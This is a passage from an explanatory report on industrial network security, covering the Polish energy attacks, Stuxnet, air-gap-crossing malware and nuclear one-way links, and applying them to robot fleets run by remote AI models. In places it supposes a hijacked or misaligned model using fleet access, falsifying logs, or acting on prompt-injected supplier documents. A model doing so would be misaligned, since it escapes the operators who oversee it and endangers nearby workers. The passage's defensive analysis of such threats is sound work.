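CERT Polska judges that the intruder had enough access to put the farms' output at risk, so continued generation is weak evidence of how well the farms had protected it. CERT Polska also found that losing all 30 farms together would not have destabilised the national grid at the time.

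To protect themselves, Polish distribution operators typically require farms to communicate with them over a serial link, a simple connection that carries a narrow set of control messages instead of general network traffic. CERT Polska says this reduces the chance that an intruder could use a farm to attack the operator's network directly. A short list of permitted robot orders works on the same principle.

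Network boundaries at the large heat plant had stopped restricting the intruder well before the attack. Suspicious activity there dated back to March 2025, though CERT Polska could not fully confirm that the same intruder was responsible for all of it. By December the intruder had accounts that allowed free movement between the plant's computers, and used them to spread a program that destroys data. Security software on the computers detected the changes to files and halted the program on more than 100 machines. A second attempt the same day also failed. At the manufacturer, the attacker used a similar program that a language model had probably written.

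It is unclear how close Poland came to a major blackout. A senior minister said the attacks came "very close" to cutting power to almost 500,000 people, according to The Record's *Poland uncovers second heat plant cyberattack that went hidden for months*. CERT Polska's account gives this less support. It says the attackers aimed to destroy data at the large plant, and it reports no threat to the grid's stability.

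### A heat plant reached through a mobile network

At about seven o'clock that morning, a steam turbine and a water treatment system stopped at another, smaller plant, which supplies heat to 50,000 residents. Contractors were doing maintenance, so the company assumed they had made a mistake and reported the stoppage only for information. CERT Polska suspected an attack because of the others that day. It spent more than three months on the case and published the results in August 2026 in its *Follow-Up Analysis of the 29 December 2025 Energy Sector Incident*.

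The intruder had worked from inside the plant, through a controller with a built-in mobile modem. The controller had never been visible on the internet, though investigators first supposed that someone had exposed it by accident. Its SIM card belonged to a private mobile network (private APN), a closed group of SIM-card devices that a carrier keeps apart from the public internet. The distribution operator managed this network and used it to communicate with equipment at many sites, including the wind farms. The heat plant and the wind farm where the intruder started had no other connection to each other.

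Several boundaries stood between the two, and each had a different gap:

| Boundary | Why it failed |
|---|---|
| Wind farm's firewall | Its login was open to the internet and asked for no second proof of identity |
| Wind farm's mobile router | It met the serial-link rule for control messages, but a separate connection for administering it led to the compromised firewall |
| Private mobile network | Any device on it could connect to any other |
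| Heat plant's mobile controller | Its administration page was reachable from the mobile network and had a factory password |
| Heat plant's internal network | The mobile controller could reach both the supervisory system and the controllers of key processes |

The router is the most instructive of these because the distribution operator had a strict rule for control messages, which the wind farm followed, but no requirement for how people administered the router. This left an ordinary network connection alongside the restricted one. A robot fleet could have the same gap if its operator vetted every movement order but checked the channel for software updates or remote support less carefully.

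The intruder apparently did not breach the heat plant's own firewall. CERT Polska found that the intruder tried to log in to it from inside the network, failed, and failed again three days later. The firewall made little difference, because the intruder had already got behind it through the mobile controller.

The intruder began searching the private network on 18 December and connected to three of the plant's process controllers on 25 December. At about 5:30 a.m. on 29 December, the intruder returned, stopped the controllers and set passwords that kept staff from restarting them. Staff began repairs at about 7:30 a.m., while the intruder was still active. They reset the controllers and reloaded saved copies of their programs, and no customer lost heat or electricity.

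The quick repair also erased the controllers' logs. Before leaving, the intruder had wrecked the mobile controller and reset the wind farm's router and firewall. The Record reports that investigators could reconstruct the intruder's route only because the router ran older software that kept its event log through a reset.

CERT Polska knows of no earlier attack that reached a control network through a private mobile network, but others may have gone unnoticed, since this one was nearly mistaken for a contractor's error. The agency then surveyed several organisations with similar networks and found that the setting that lets all members connect to one another was common in Poland. It believes the same is true in many other countries, but gives no count of networks for either claim.

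CERT Polska's main recommendation is to turn on client isolation, which stops devices on the private network from connecting to one another. If some devices must communicate, the owner should assess what would happen if an intruder took over one of them. CERT Polska also tells plants to treat the private network as untrusted, with controls at least as strict as those on a connection to the company's wider network. A plant that can't check how the private network is set up should trust it no more than the internet.

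The other advice is to allow the device that joins the mobile network to the plant only the connections it needs, monitor its traffic for anything unusual and store its logs centrally. Plants should also change factory passwords, remove administration pages from the mobile side and include private networks in security tests. Most of this is routine for equipment on the internet, but engineers had presumably skipped it here because they believed the carrier already kept strangers out.

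Sources disagree about which of two Russian groups carried out the Polish attacks. CERT Polska found that the attacker's servers and routers largely matched those of Static Tundra, also known as Berserk Bear, which the FBI has linked to Center 16 of Russia's Federal Security Service. Euromaidan Press' *Poland traces December cyberattacks on 30 energy sites to Russian spy agency* reports that the security company ESET tied the malware to a different group. Dragos' *Launched* (2026) attributes the attacks to Electrum, one of two groups that Dragos holds responsible for the Ukrainian blackouts. Electrum is Dragos' name for the group others call Sandworm, which OT Security Notes identify as a unit of Russian military intelligence.

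In July 2026 the UK and the EU formally blamed Center 16 and imposed sanctions, according to The Record's *Russia's FSB blamed for Poland grid attack*. CERT Polska does not name a culprit in its later report on the smaller plant. Knowing who was responsible matters for predicting the next target, but either group could have exploited the security gaps listed in the table.

### Mobile robots on the same kind of network

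Private mobile networks suit robots that travel beyond Wi-Fi range, such as delivery robots and tractors. They give these robots a connection that strangers on the internet can't reach. The Record notes that the energy industry regards these networks as secure and isolated, and a robot operator could easily see them the same way.

If all members can connect to one another, however, a single compromised robot, charging station or router has a network path to every machine in the group. The group may also be larger than any one customer realises, because a robot maker could run one private network for all its customers. That would put a hospital's robots and a warehouse's robots on the same network, much as the Polish operator's network joined a wind farm to a heat plant. Similar openness let the Jeep researchers reach the car from a phone on the same carrier's network.

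Client isolation should be very easy for most fleets to adopt. Robots usually take orders from a fleet manager and don't need to connect directly to one another, and one setting can cover every robot at once, as Sprint's block did for the Jeeps. Robots that coordinate directly, for example to avoid collisions at a junction, would need exceptions. An operator could list those exceptions and treat each as a possible path for an intruder.

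Isolating the robots from one another would not contain a hijacked remote model, because the fleet manager must still be able to reach all of them. Credentials that each cover only some of the robots suit this problem better, and they resemble the limits that E-ISAC and SANS proposed for dispatchers. Such credentials would contain a fault in one session of the model. They would help less if several sessions read the same planted instruction, or if the model itself had bad goals, because the sessions could then all fail at once.

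### How often segmentation fails

The Ukrainian and Polish cases are well-documented failures, so they can't show how typical such failures are. Broader figures exist, but they come from security companies' clients and from people who chose to answer a survey.

The most direct figure is from Dragos, whose staff found poor segmentation between office and control networks in 81% of their assessments. They were judging the networks' design, not counting how often someone crossed the boundary. In 56% of penetration tests, hired testers attacking a client's network misused tools already on it without setting off an alert. The intruders in Ukraine similarly relied on software the companies had installed themselves.

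Dragos also reports that 73% of all the incidents it has responded to involved stolen logins for a VPN or a jump host, an intermediate computer through which staff enter a protected network. Its summary gives no sample sizes, and companies that hire Dragos may be more worried or more careful than average. Because the 73% figure covers only incidents, it shows that remote access is a common way in but doesn't measure what share of remote-access systems fail. Dragos also has a commercial interest in the gaps it finds, because it sells monitoring for industrial networks.

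The other main source, *State of ICS/OT Security 2025* (Christopher, 2025), is a survey of 330 people who work in industrial organisations. Of these, 22% knew of at least one security incident in their control systems during the previous year. Half of the incidents involved unauthorised access from outside, and 40% disrupted operations. Only 13% of organisations had fully introduced advanced controls on remote access, such as recording each session.

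If every respondent answered the question, 22% is about 70 organisations, so the breakdown of incidents is based on a small group. The survey also covers only incidents that respondents noticed. Just under half of them had detection tools designed for control systems, and the operator of the Polish heat plant would probably have reported no incident if CERT Polska had not investigated. But people who have suffered an attack may be more willing to fill in a survey about attacks, which would raise the figure.

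A robot operator cannot safely assume that network zones are separate because a diagram shows them that way. Both sources identify remote access as a frequent weakness, and a remote model is a permanent form of remote access. An operator can test the separation by having someone try to reach a robot from the office network, the guest Wi-Fi and another robot's SIM card.

### What segmentation achieved

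CISA ran tests of this kind on two American organisations, using its own team as the attacker. WaterISAC's *CISA’s Red Team Advisory Puts a Water Utility Under the Microscope* (2026) reports that the team gained full control of both organisations' networks. One, a government services organisation, never noticed. The other, a water utility, cut off the three compromised computers after 2, 10 and 20 minutes, and later stopped the team from getting into its control network.

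The testers found a gap in the utility's network segmentation, a login for the gateway computer that led to the control network. But that computer had no outgoing internet access, so their software could not run on it, and the utility's security staff then quarantined it, according to Security Affairs' *CISA Red Team Fully Compromised Two Critical Infrastructure Orgs*. Two organisations are too few to give a success rate, but the testers used the same kind of test on both, and WaterISAC attributes the difference in outcome to staff who knew what normal activity looked like and had the authority to act quickly.

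The barriers in Poland and Ukraine also slowed the attackers, but the defenders mostly failed to use the extra time. In the eleven days between the first search of the Polish mobile network and the sabotage at the smaller plant, the intruder probed the firewall, searched the internal network and tried logins, and nobody at the plant noticed. Idaho National Laboratory identified 31 techniques in the 2016 attack, 29 of which came before the event that triggered the investigation. Each of those 29 gave the defenders a chance to detect the intruders before the power went out.

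Similar barriers around a robot fleet would probably delay an outside attacker for a similar time, which the fleet's operators could use to respond if they were monitoring the network. The barriers would not delay a hijacked or misaligned remote model, because it already has access to the network.

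## Stuxnet and other malware that crossed air gaps

The intruders in Ukraine and Poland sent their commands over a network, which an air gap would prevent. The best-known attack on an air-gapped site was at Natanz, Iran's uranium enrichment plant, where malware called Stuxnet tampered with the machinery, perhaps for years, before security researchers identified it in 2010.

### How the code got into Natanz

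Natanz enriches uranium in gas centrifuges, which spin at very high speed to separate lighter uranium from heavier. Small industrial computers control the motors and valves, and engineers program these controllers from ordinary Windows computers, often laptops. Symantec's *Stuxnet Dossier* explains that these Windows computers often have no connection to the internet or even to a plant's internal network. This describes common industry practice, as Symantec's researchers had not inspected Natanz.

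People still had to carry programs to the controllers, and outside contractors did some of this work. Langner (2013) argues in *To Kill a Centrifuge* that the attackers infected these contractors, whose security was much weaker than the plant's, and that the contractors unknowingly brought the code in on laptops and memory sticks. The guards had no reason to stop them, since the contractors were there to connect that equipment. Symantec suggests a similar route but also allows for a willing insider, and calls its whole scenario speculation.

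The infection records fit Langner's account fairly well. Each copy of Stuxnet kept a list of the computers it had passed through, and Symantec used these lists to trace about 12,000 infections back to ten initial ones at five organisations, all with a presence in Iran. The initial infections came between 12 hours and 28 days after the attackers had finished that version of Stuxnet, but this was only the time it took to reach a computer outside the plant.

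The attackers changed how Stuxnet spread. In *Stuxnet 0.5*, McDonald, O Murchu and colleagues date the oldest known version to November 2007 or earlier and report that it spread only through the project files engineers use to program controllers. Later versions could also copy themselves across local networks and onto memory sticks. Langner suspects that the attackers had lost direct access to the people who worked on the controllers, so the code had to spread by itself.

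Stuxnet also travelled outwards, and by late September 2010 Symantec had counted about 100,000 infected computers, roughly 60% of them in Iran. Langner thinks that contractors carried it from Natanz to their other clients, some of whom had remote connections to sites abroad. He rejects the popular story that a programming error let it escape onto the internet.

Before malware reached Iran's nuclear programme through its suppliers, saboteurs had already supplied it with tampered mechanical and electrical equipment, as Langner notes. An isolated plant still has to buy parts, and an air gap does nothing to check them for tampering.

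### Failing centrifuges and normal-looking screens

Stuxnet contained two attacks. The older one took over the system that protected the centrifuges from excess pressure and let the pressure rise, which put extra stress on the rotors. The newer one, from 2009, changed the rotors' speed. About once a month, it either ran them a third too fast for 15 minutes or slowed them almost to a stop and then sped them up again.

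In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 centrifuges at Natanz. Albright, Brannan and Walrond (2010), in *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, thought Stuxnet could be the cause, because the losses were high even for a model that often broke, but they called their assessment preliminary. Langner points out that nobody has published how many controllers the code reached, and that the breakages could have had another cause. He still estimates that Stuxnet set the programme back by two years, but this can only be a rough guess if the damage is uncertain. He thinks the attackers deliberately kept the damage small so that Iran's engineers would blame their unreliable machines.

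The engineers' screens gave them little reason to suspect anything else. Langner found that the pressure attack recorded 21 seconds of normal sensor data and played it to the control room on repeat. Many accounts say that Stuxnet did this in general, but he found it only in the pressure attack. In the speed attack, the controller's normal program stopped running for up to an hour, so any screen that drew on the controller would have kept showing the last stored speed. The unchanging number looked right because centrifuges normally run at a constant speed. Langner adds that staff could have heard the change in a hall full of centrifuges if they had taken off their ear protection.

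In both attacks, the readings passed through the same controllers that Stuxnet had taken over. A fleet manager has a similar weakness if it gets a robot's position and speed only from the robot's own computer. A camera on the warehouse wall would provide an independent check, as listening to the centrifuges would have done for Stuxnet.

### Sabotage without a connection

Stuxnet could contact its creators' servers from any infected computer that had internet access. The computers that programmed the controllers probably had none, so according to Symantec the creators built everything the sabotage required into the code. On a controller, the code checked whether it had found the right equipment and then acted on its own schedule, without anyone having to send it a command.

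Langner found that Stuxnet's creators had no way to disable the code on an infected controller, short of telephoning the plant and explaining how to remove it. In August 2010 Iran's national telecommunications provider blocked traffic to their servers. Symantec stopped recording new Iranian infections on 22 August, most likely because infected computers could no longer contact the servers. The block ended the creators' remaining online control, but code already on a controller could keep running without them.

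This independence required extensive preparation. An intruder at a Ukrainian workstation could look at the screen and decide which breaker to open next, whereas Stuxnet's developers had to anticipate what the code would find. Langner concludes that they must have tested it on a working set of centrifuges filled with real uranium gas. Even so, a small change at the plant could have made the pressure attack useless, and Iran did later change how many centrifuges it grouped together.

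Natanz shows another limit of the isolation plan described in the first section. Cutting a robot fleet's connection has no effect on harmful code already on the robots. If a misaligned model runs on a server inside the site, an air gap prevents it from using the network to copy itself elsewhere or reach outside machines, but does not protect the people working beside the robots.

### Espionage by USB drive

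Most malware known to have crossed air gaps was built for spying. ESET (2021) compared all 17 then publicly known "frameworks" for attacking isolated networks. ESET defines a framework as malware that sets up a hidden offline channel between an isolated system and the attacker, either two-way or outward only. The 17 frameworks span about 15 years, and four of them came to light in the first half of 2020.

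All 17 malware frameworks were built for Windows computers, used USB drives to cross the air gap, and carried out some form of espionage. Stuxnet, for example, collected information about engineering projects on the computers it infected, according to SecurityWeek's *17 Malware Frameworks Target Air-Gapped Systems for Espionage*.

The espionage finding partly reflects ESET's definition, which excludes malware that crosses an air gap and causes damage but never communicates outward. The study is therefore good evidence of how spies reach isolated computers, but weaker evidence that saboteurs rarely try to. ESET also had no samples of three of the frameworks and knew of them only from leaked documents.

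Most of the frameworks relied on an infected computer with internet access, which passed data to and from the isolated one whenever somebody moved a USB drive between them. In rarer cases, an accomplice at the site handled the drive. About half of the frameworks could only send data out, so the attacker could not change the malware's instructions once it was inside. Most of the others accepted only a few simple commands.

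Even with a two-way framework, each command had to wait until somebody carried a drive across the air gap, and the reply had to wait for the return trip. An attacker can steal documents despite those delays but can't steer a robot in real time.

In 2024 ESET also described an espionage group called GoldenJackal, which had built two toolsets for isolated systems within five years. ESET thought this quite unusual for one group. The first toolset was on computers at a South Asian country's embassy in Belarus in 2019. The group used the second, which was more flexible, to repeatedly attack a government organisation in an EU country between May 2022 and March 2024. ESET could not establish how the group first got in, and it inferred some parts of the earlier toolset without finding them.

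Attackers still build tools that use removable drives to cross air gaps. In December 2025 the security company Zscaler found a campaign by APT37, a group backed by North Korea. Park (2026), in *APT37 Adds New Capabilities for Air-Gapped Networks*, reports that some of the group's tools use removable drives to carry commands to isolated computers and bring data back. Other tools in the campaign record keystrokes, sound and video. Park does not identify any isolated network that the group entered, so the campaign is evidence of what the tools can do and, presumably, what the group wanted.

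Researchers, notably Mordechai Guri's team at Ben-Gurion University of the Negev, have also shown in laboratories many ways a computer can leak data across an air gap through sound, light or radio waves. These techniques generally depend on malware already being on the isolated machine, and the signals tend to carry little data over short distances. ESET found reports of such attacks outside the laboratory but no publicly documented, peer-reviewed case. *Jumping the air gap*, NorthSec's summary of a 2022 talk by ESET researchers, advises defenders to deal with removable drives first, which still seems right for almost any robot operator.

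### Map updates at a drone base

In September 2011, the U.S. Air Force found malware on stand-alone computers at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, where pilots operated drones over Afghanistan (U.S. Air Force, 2011). The malware was also on portable hard drives that the Air Force had approved for moving information between systems. Wired magazine reported that staff used the drives to load map updates (cited in *US Air Force calls drone fleet virus a 'nuisance'*, 2011).

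The Air Force described the malware as a common type that steals login details, denied that it recorded keystrokes, and said it never threatened the drones. It said the infected computers supported drone operations from the ground but were separate from the system pilots used to fly the drones. The head of US Strategic Command gave the same account in Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Treating a Virus*, adding that the virus had probably arrived when somebody replaced a hard drive. Some caution is reasonable because these statements come from the organisation that was infected and conflict with earlier press reports, which the Air Force set out to correct.

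The Air Force already knew that removable media could spread malware. F.E. Warren Air Force Base's *Flash media possible cause of Predator drone virus* reports that in 2008 such media had helped a worm called agent.btz reach hundreds of thousands of US military computers. Strategic Command then suspended the use of memory sticks and camera cards. Three years later the base still had approved drives, presumably because the drones needed new maps.

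A robot fleet behind an air gap would also need files from outside, including new maps when a warehouse moves its shelves, firmware fixes from the robots' makers, and eventually a newer model if the company runs its own. Staff would have to bring these files in, and a fleet manager may then distribute one file to every robot on the site. An infected update could therefore affect far more machines than an infected drive plugged into a single laptop.

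If the site has a language model inside the air gap, plain text carried in can also be harmful. A virus scanner looks for malicious programs, so it would probably pass a supplier's document that contained instructions addressed to the model. This would be the same prompt injection that CISA warns about on connected systems.

### The attempts that nobody counted

ESET's total counts only attack tools that somebody discovered, most of which had worked at least once, so it can't be read as a failure rate for air gaps. Nobody knows how many infected drives were never plugged in, were caught by a scan at the entrance, or were plugged into a computer that the malware could not use. There is also no count of attackers who chose another target after learning that a site was isolated, though this may be the most common way an air gap succeeds.

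ESET's figure of 17 frameworks also isn't comparable with the survey results in the previous section, because ESET counted sets of tools, each of which could have many victims or none, while the survey counted people who had noticed an incident.

Other malware has probably crossed air gaps without being discovered. Security companies find new malware largely through reports that their products send from customers' computers, and ESET notes that isolated computers send no such reports. One framework, USBStealer, dates from 2005, but nobody described it publicly until 2014. Most frameworks seemed to go out of use soon after exposure, but SecurityWeek suggests that they may have gone undetected because security software on isolated machines had not received the updates it needed to recognise them.

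Malware can go unrecognised even when antivirus companies can examine it. In 2007 somebody submitted an early version of Stuxnet to VirusTotal, a public service that checks files for malware, and no antivirus company understood what it was. The attackers were less careful with a later version, which spread aggressively and was much easier to spot. Langner doubts that anyone would have noticed the early version without it.

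SentinelOne's *fast16* (2026) describes an even older example, a sabotage tool built in 2005. A copy had been on VirusTotal for nearly a decade with almost no detections. The tool, fast16, altered the results of high-precision engineering software and spread to other computers at the same site, so that a second computer would give the same wrong answer. Symantec later concluded that the targets were simulations of nuclear weapons, according to The Hacker News' *Pre-Stuxnet Fast16 Malware Tampered with Nuclear Weapons Simulations* (2026). Nobody has shown that fast16 crossed an air gap. But if sabotage code could go unexplained for two decades, the absence of known cases at isolated sites is weak evidence that there were none.

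An operator could collect better figures at its own site. It could scan every drive at the entrance and log what the scanner stops, and a tester could leave harmless marked drives around the building and count how many are plugged into a computer. These figures would measure ordinary carelessness, but they would not reveal a skilled attack that got through.

### Which obstacles AI removes

An air gap prevents live control through the network, so an attacker who wants to cause damage must prepare code that can act alone, then rely on a person, a purchased product or an update to carry it in. AI makes some of this work much easier but barely changes the rest.

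AI models can now do much of the programming needed to build malware that crosses air gaps, and this is where they most clearly reduce the work. Symantec estimated that Stuxnet took five to ten core developers about six months, not counting testers and managers. ESET observed in its GoldenJackal report that only well-resourced groups had so far built frameworks for attacking isolated networks, because the work demanded so much more than an ordinary intrusion. Operators should not expect that difficulty to keep limiting such attacks to well-resourced groups.

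ZionSiphon was an early, failed attempt by less skilled people to attack Israeli water treatment and desalination plants with malware meant to spread by USB drive. The Hacker News' *Researchers Detect ZionSiphon Malware* (2026) reported the security company Darktrace's finding that the malware was meant to interfere with chlorine and pressure. Dragos' *ZionSiphon* concluded that its developers had used a language model and that the malware was broken throughout, including the part that was supposed to infect USB drives. The program and file names it searched for at the plants were fictional, probably guesses by the model.

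The sample dates from June 2025 at the latest, so its programming errors are weak evidence of what models could write at the end of 2026. The invented file names are more informative, because even a model that made fewer coding mistakes could not know how a particular plant had set up its equipment unless somebody gave it that information. Dragos estimated that a working version would need months of research and probably an intrusion into the plant to learn how it operated. Nozomi Networks' *ZionSiphon* adds that even working code would face the physical limits of the pumps, automatic safeguards and human operators. Dragos counts fewer than ten publicly known malware samples that could threaten industrial control systems, according to CyberScoop's *Dragos*.

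Robots are easier for an attacker to study than Natanz, which was unique and secret. Anyone can buy a Unitree G1 or a Shark vacuum, as the researchers in the second section did, and study it at home. Langner made a similar point about power stations and chemical plants, which use standard products from a handful of suppliers. The attacker would still lack the layout of a particular warehouse and its local settings. That matters a good deal to someone who wants a robot to hit a particular person, though perhaps not much to someone who only wants the robots to stop working.

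AI helps an attacker least with crossing the air gap itself. A model can write a convincing email to a contractor or search stolen documents for the name of the firm that services the robots, and both would make it easier to infect a laptop outside the site. But it can't make the contractor visit sooner or open a USB port that the operator has removed. These limits depend on physical access, which the site controls, so they hold regardless of the attacker's skill.

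Most of the defences that ESET recommends, as SecurityWeek lists them, aim to stop malware from entering on USB drives. They include disabling USB ports on isolated computers, cleaning drives before anyone connects them, and preventing programs from running directly from a drive. ESET also advises keeping isolated systems up to date. Frequent updates fix known flaws sooner, but each one has to be brought in from outside, which gives an attacker another chance to get malware carried in. For robots whose software changes every few weeks, operators probably need a single guarded entry point where staff check each update before it reaches any machine.

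## Nuclear plants and one-way links

A contractor also provided the way into Davis-Besse, a nuclear power plant in Ohio, but over a data line rather than on a memory stick. On 25 January 2003, a worm called Slammer was spreading across the internet, copying itself from one computer to the next without anyone's help. Nobody had aimed it at a power plant, but it got into the plant's network and produced so much traffic that the computers there could no longer communicate.

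FirstEnergy Nuclear, which ran the plant, had a firewall that would have blocked the worm. *Potential Vulnerability of Plant Computer Network to Worm Infection* (2003), a notice that the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) sent to other plants, explains how the worm bypassed it. A consultant had a data line that connected to the company's office network behind the firewall. The worm infected a server at the consultant's firm and came in along that line. The office network was linked to the plant network, with no firewall between them until the company installed one afterwards.

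By 4:50 p.m. the operators had lost the display that summarises the reactor's safety readings, and it stayed down for 4 hours and 50 minutes. The plant's process computer failed soon after and was out for more than six hours. The NRC did not consider the event significant, because the worm had no effect on the plant's control and protection functions. Luckily, the reactor had also been out of operation since February 2002, when workers found a hole in the steel cap over the reactor vessel, according to CBS News. HITB's *Slammer worm crashed Ohio nuke plant network* (2003) reports that the safety display also had an analogue backup that the worm could not affect.

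Eleven months before the worm arrived, the NRC had ordered plants to look for outside connections that bypassed their defences. FirstEnergy's IT staff handled the order but never told the engineers who maintained the plant's computers. Those engineers also didn't know about a Microsoft patch, released six months before the worm, that would have stopped the infection.

The plant's protection functions had a stronger defence than the firewall. OODA Loop (2003) quotes the NRC as stating that its regulations required safety-related systems to be isolated or to have "send-only communication". Engineers today usually build a send-only connection with a one-way link.

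### How a one-way link works

A typical one-way link is an optical fibre with a transmitter (a light source) on the protected network and a receiver (a light sensor) on the outside network. Data leaves the protected network as pulses of light. The receiver has no part that could send a pulse back, and no second fibre runs in the other direction.

Most network software doesn't work over a one-way link because it needs replies. A computer sending a file normally waits for the receiver to confirm that each piece has arrived, and resends any that went missing. One-way links therefore come with a program on each side. The program on the protected side accepts the file and issues the confirmations itself, as if it were the destination, then sends the contents across in a form that needs no reply. The program on the outside reassembles the file and delivers it over a new, ordinary connection. The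 Australian Cyber Security Centre (2019) calls this "network protocol termination" and lists it alongside one-way flow as a purpose of data diodes.

The sender gets no confirmation that the data arrived. Designers partly make up for this by sending everything more than once and numbering the messages so that the receiver can detect a gap. The receiver still can't request the missing data, so someone on the outside has to see the alarm and telephone.

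In return, the operator gets a guarantee that doesn't depend on software. An intruder who controlled every computer on the outside, and the receiving program, still couldn't send anything inwards through the link. The intruder at the Polish wind farms had administrator rights on the firewall and could rewrite its rules, but a one-way link has no such rules.

The guarantee covers only one link and one direction. The hardware doesn't check whether the data is true, so a controller infected like those at Natanz could send out false readings. Malware on the protected side could also use the link to send out secrets. Slammer needed no reply from the machines it infected, so it would have passed through a one-way link pointing into the plant, but not one pointing out. Military networks often point the link inwards to take in data without letting secrets out. To keep out orders from outside, a plant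 or a robot fleet needs the link to point outwards.

### The American rule and its levels

In March 2009, six years after Slammer, the NRC issued a cybersecurity rule for power reactors, 10 CFR 73.54, *Protection of digital computer and communication systems and networks*. Operators must protect the computers and networks involved in safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with any support systems whose failure would harm those functions. They must use several layers of defence and be able to detect an attack, respond to it and recover. The rule doesn't mention network levels or one-way links.

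Those come from Regulatory Guide 5.71, which describes one acceptable way to comply and is not binding. The NRC issued the guide's first revision in February 2023 (Nuclear Regulatory Commission, *Cyber Security Programs for Nuclear Power Reactors*, 2023). The 2022 draft of that revision, published by the NRC under the same title, sets out five levels that correspond roughly to the rings of physical security around a reactor. The numbers run the opposite way from the Purdue model in the first section, so level 4 is the most protected.

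| Level | Comparable physical area | Data it may send or receive |
|---|---|---|
| 4 | Vital area | Sends to level 3, receives nothing from below |
| 3 | Protected area | Sends to level 2, receives nothing from below |
| 2 | Rest of the owner's site | Exchanges data with lower levels through a device that enforces the site's rules |
| 1 | Company offices | As for level 2 |
| 0 | Public area | As for level 2 |

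Safety and security systems belong at level 4, together with the equipment they depend on. The draft recommends hardware over software for enforcing the one-way flows. It also says that lower levels should start communication with higher ones only by exception, and that each exception needs a written justification and a risk analysis. This standard is demanding, but an operator could still argue for a connection into a higher level.

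The NRC also warns that a data diode alone is not enough to comply. Attackers can go around it through suppliers, portable drives, wireless connections or physical presence in the plant. Updates for equipment behind the diode have to come in by some other route, and the draft asks operators to check that each update contains no known malware and has not been altered on the way. A check for known malware can miss malware that nobody has identified yet. Antivirus companies had an early copy of Stuxnet for a long time without recognising it.

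Public documents don't clearly show how closely plants follow this design. The NRC Office of the Inspector General's *Audit of the U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Cybersecurity Inspection Program* (2026) reports that only one of the 55 operating plants based its security plan on the NRC's guide. The other 54 used an industry template that the NRC had endorsed. Between January 2022 and September 2025, inspectors found 339 deficiencies in the plants' cybersecurity, more than in any other area of security. A deficiency is a failure to meet a requirement and doesn't imply a break-in. The audit doesn't specify how many deficiencies concerned one-way links. Some operators blamed unclear guidance and inspectors who interpreted it differently. The auditors judged the inspection programme fundamentally sound, though eight of its 24 inspectors had less than a year's experience.

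The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) is reducing its scrutiny of plants. In 2026 it began inspecting each plant's cybersecurity every three years instead of every two, with a smaller team. In June its *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026) proposed replacing many detailed security requirements with broader performance goals. The NRC also released a draft second revision of the guide that month.

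The Nuclear Regulatory Commission's *Establishing Risk-Informed and Technology-Inclusive Cybersecurity Programs for Commercial Nuclear Plants* (2026) contains draft guidance for an alternative rule for newer reactor designs. Under this guidance, an operator first works out which accidents or break-ins a cyberattack could cause, and then how much protection each system needs. This approach would suit robots well, because a vacuum cleaner and a forklift on the same network can do very different amounts of harm.

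### The intrusion at Wolf Creek

In May 2017 intruders entered the network of the company that operates Wolf Creek, a nuclear plant in Kansas. The Justice Department's *Indictment* (2021) charges three officers of Center 16, the Russian intelligence unit that the UK and the EU later blamed for the attacks in Poland. It alleges that the group sent emails to eight employees, some written as if from a job applicant with experience in control systems. From 11 to 29 May the intruders used at least two employees' accounts, moved between computers and collected more logins.

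All of this happened on the business network, which the indictment describes as "not directly connected to any ICS/SCADA devices" (the plant's industrial controls). Fortune (2022) also reports that the intrusion was limited to the business network, but its account relies on the US government's, so it adds little independent support.

Wolf Creek may have been a success for one-way links, but the indictment mentions neither such a link nor any attempt to cross into the plant's controls. "Not directly connected" could describe a diode, an air gap or a chain of other computers in between. The intruders may have found a barrier they couldn't pass, or they may have been gathering logins for later. In Ukraine, the attackers spent more than six months in the office networks before they caused a blackout, whereas the Wolf Creek charges cover less than three weeks. The public record is consistent with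 effective separation, but it can't show which part of the plant's defences was responsible, or whether the intruders ever tested it.

An earlier campaign described in the same indictment is more worrying for anyone who relies on a diode. Between 2012 and 2014, the group allegedly hid malware in software that makers of industrial control equipment offered to their customers. By this and other means, it infected more than 17,000 devices worldwide. One of the tampered programs turned up on a control device at an American power plant. The indictment doesn't describe how that device was connected, but a customer with a one-way link would still have had to bring in the maker's software somehow. Checking the file for changes in transit would probably not have helped, because the intruders had altered it before the customer downloaded it.

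### What a robot fleet could send one way

A reactor's protection system can work without outside orders, so it is well suited to a one-way link. A robot that depends on a remote model needs those orders, but many of the other connections in a robot fleet only need to send information out.

| Fleet function | Outbound one-way link? | Practical consequence |
|---|---|---|
| Battery, fault and position data | Yes | The maker can spot a failing motor but can't ask the robot to run a test |
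| Logs for investigators | Yes | Nobody outside can request a missing entry again |
| Camera feeds | Yes | Viewers can watch but can't turn the camera |
| Orders from a remote model | No | The robots need a two-way connection or a model on site |
| Emergency stop from off site | No | Someone at the site has to be able to stop the robots |
| Maps, firmware and new models | No | Staff have to bring them in separately |
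| Remote repair | No | The technician has to visit or guide someone by telephone |

Logs are probably the best place to start, because an intruder can erase them by resetting a device, as happened in Poland. If a fleet sent copies of its logs through a one-way link to a store that only adds records, an intruder in the fleet's network or a misbehaving remote model could fill the store with junk records but couldn't erase existing ones. The model might still falsify later entries if it controlled the computer that wrote them, which is another reason to have an independent camera.

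A one-way link can also help keep a model away from machines it wasn't assigned. Suppose a model that directs warehouse carts needs data on whether the loading-dock door is open, but should never open it. The door's controller could send the door's position to the fleet network through a one-way link and accept nothing back. The model could not operate the door through that link, even if an outsider had hijacked the model or stolen an administrator's password. A firewall rule could block the same commands and would cost less, but somebody could change the rule. Each group of machines needs its own one-way link, so this makes most sense for a few that could do serious harm, such as fire doors, lifts and gas valves.

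A company that runs its model on site can also put a one-way link around the whole fleet. The robots and the model exchange data freely inside, and reports go out to the office through the link, but nothing comes back in. This protects the fleet from outsiders on the network about as well as an air gap does, and lets managers see what is happening. Like an air gap, it doesn't limit the model inside.

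Many commercial robots would not work behind such a link without changes. A robot that has to log in to its maker's cloud can't finish logging in if the link blocks the server's reply. Software on the protected side can send simple confirmations in the server's place, but it can't produce a security token that only the maker's server can issue. A buyer who plans to use a one-way link should check before the purchase whether the robots can send their data to a local computer instead.

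### Exceptions that reopen the path

A one-way link is easiest to maintain around equipment that rarely changes. NRC inspectors told the auditors that most plants had not significantly changed their cybersecurity programmes since 2021. When a fleet gets new software every few weeks, its operators have far more occasions to make exceptions, and each exception creates a way in that bypasses the link.

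Besides checking each update on its way in, staff could test it on one robot, away from people. This would catch some faults that a malware scan misses, but not code designed to activate later.

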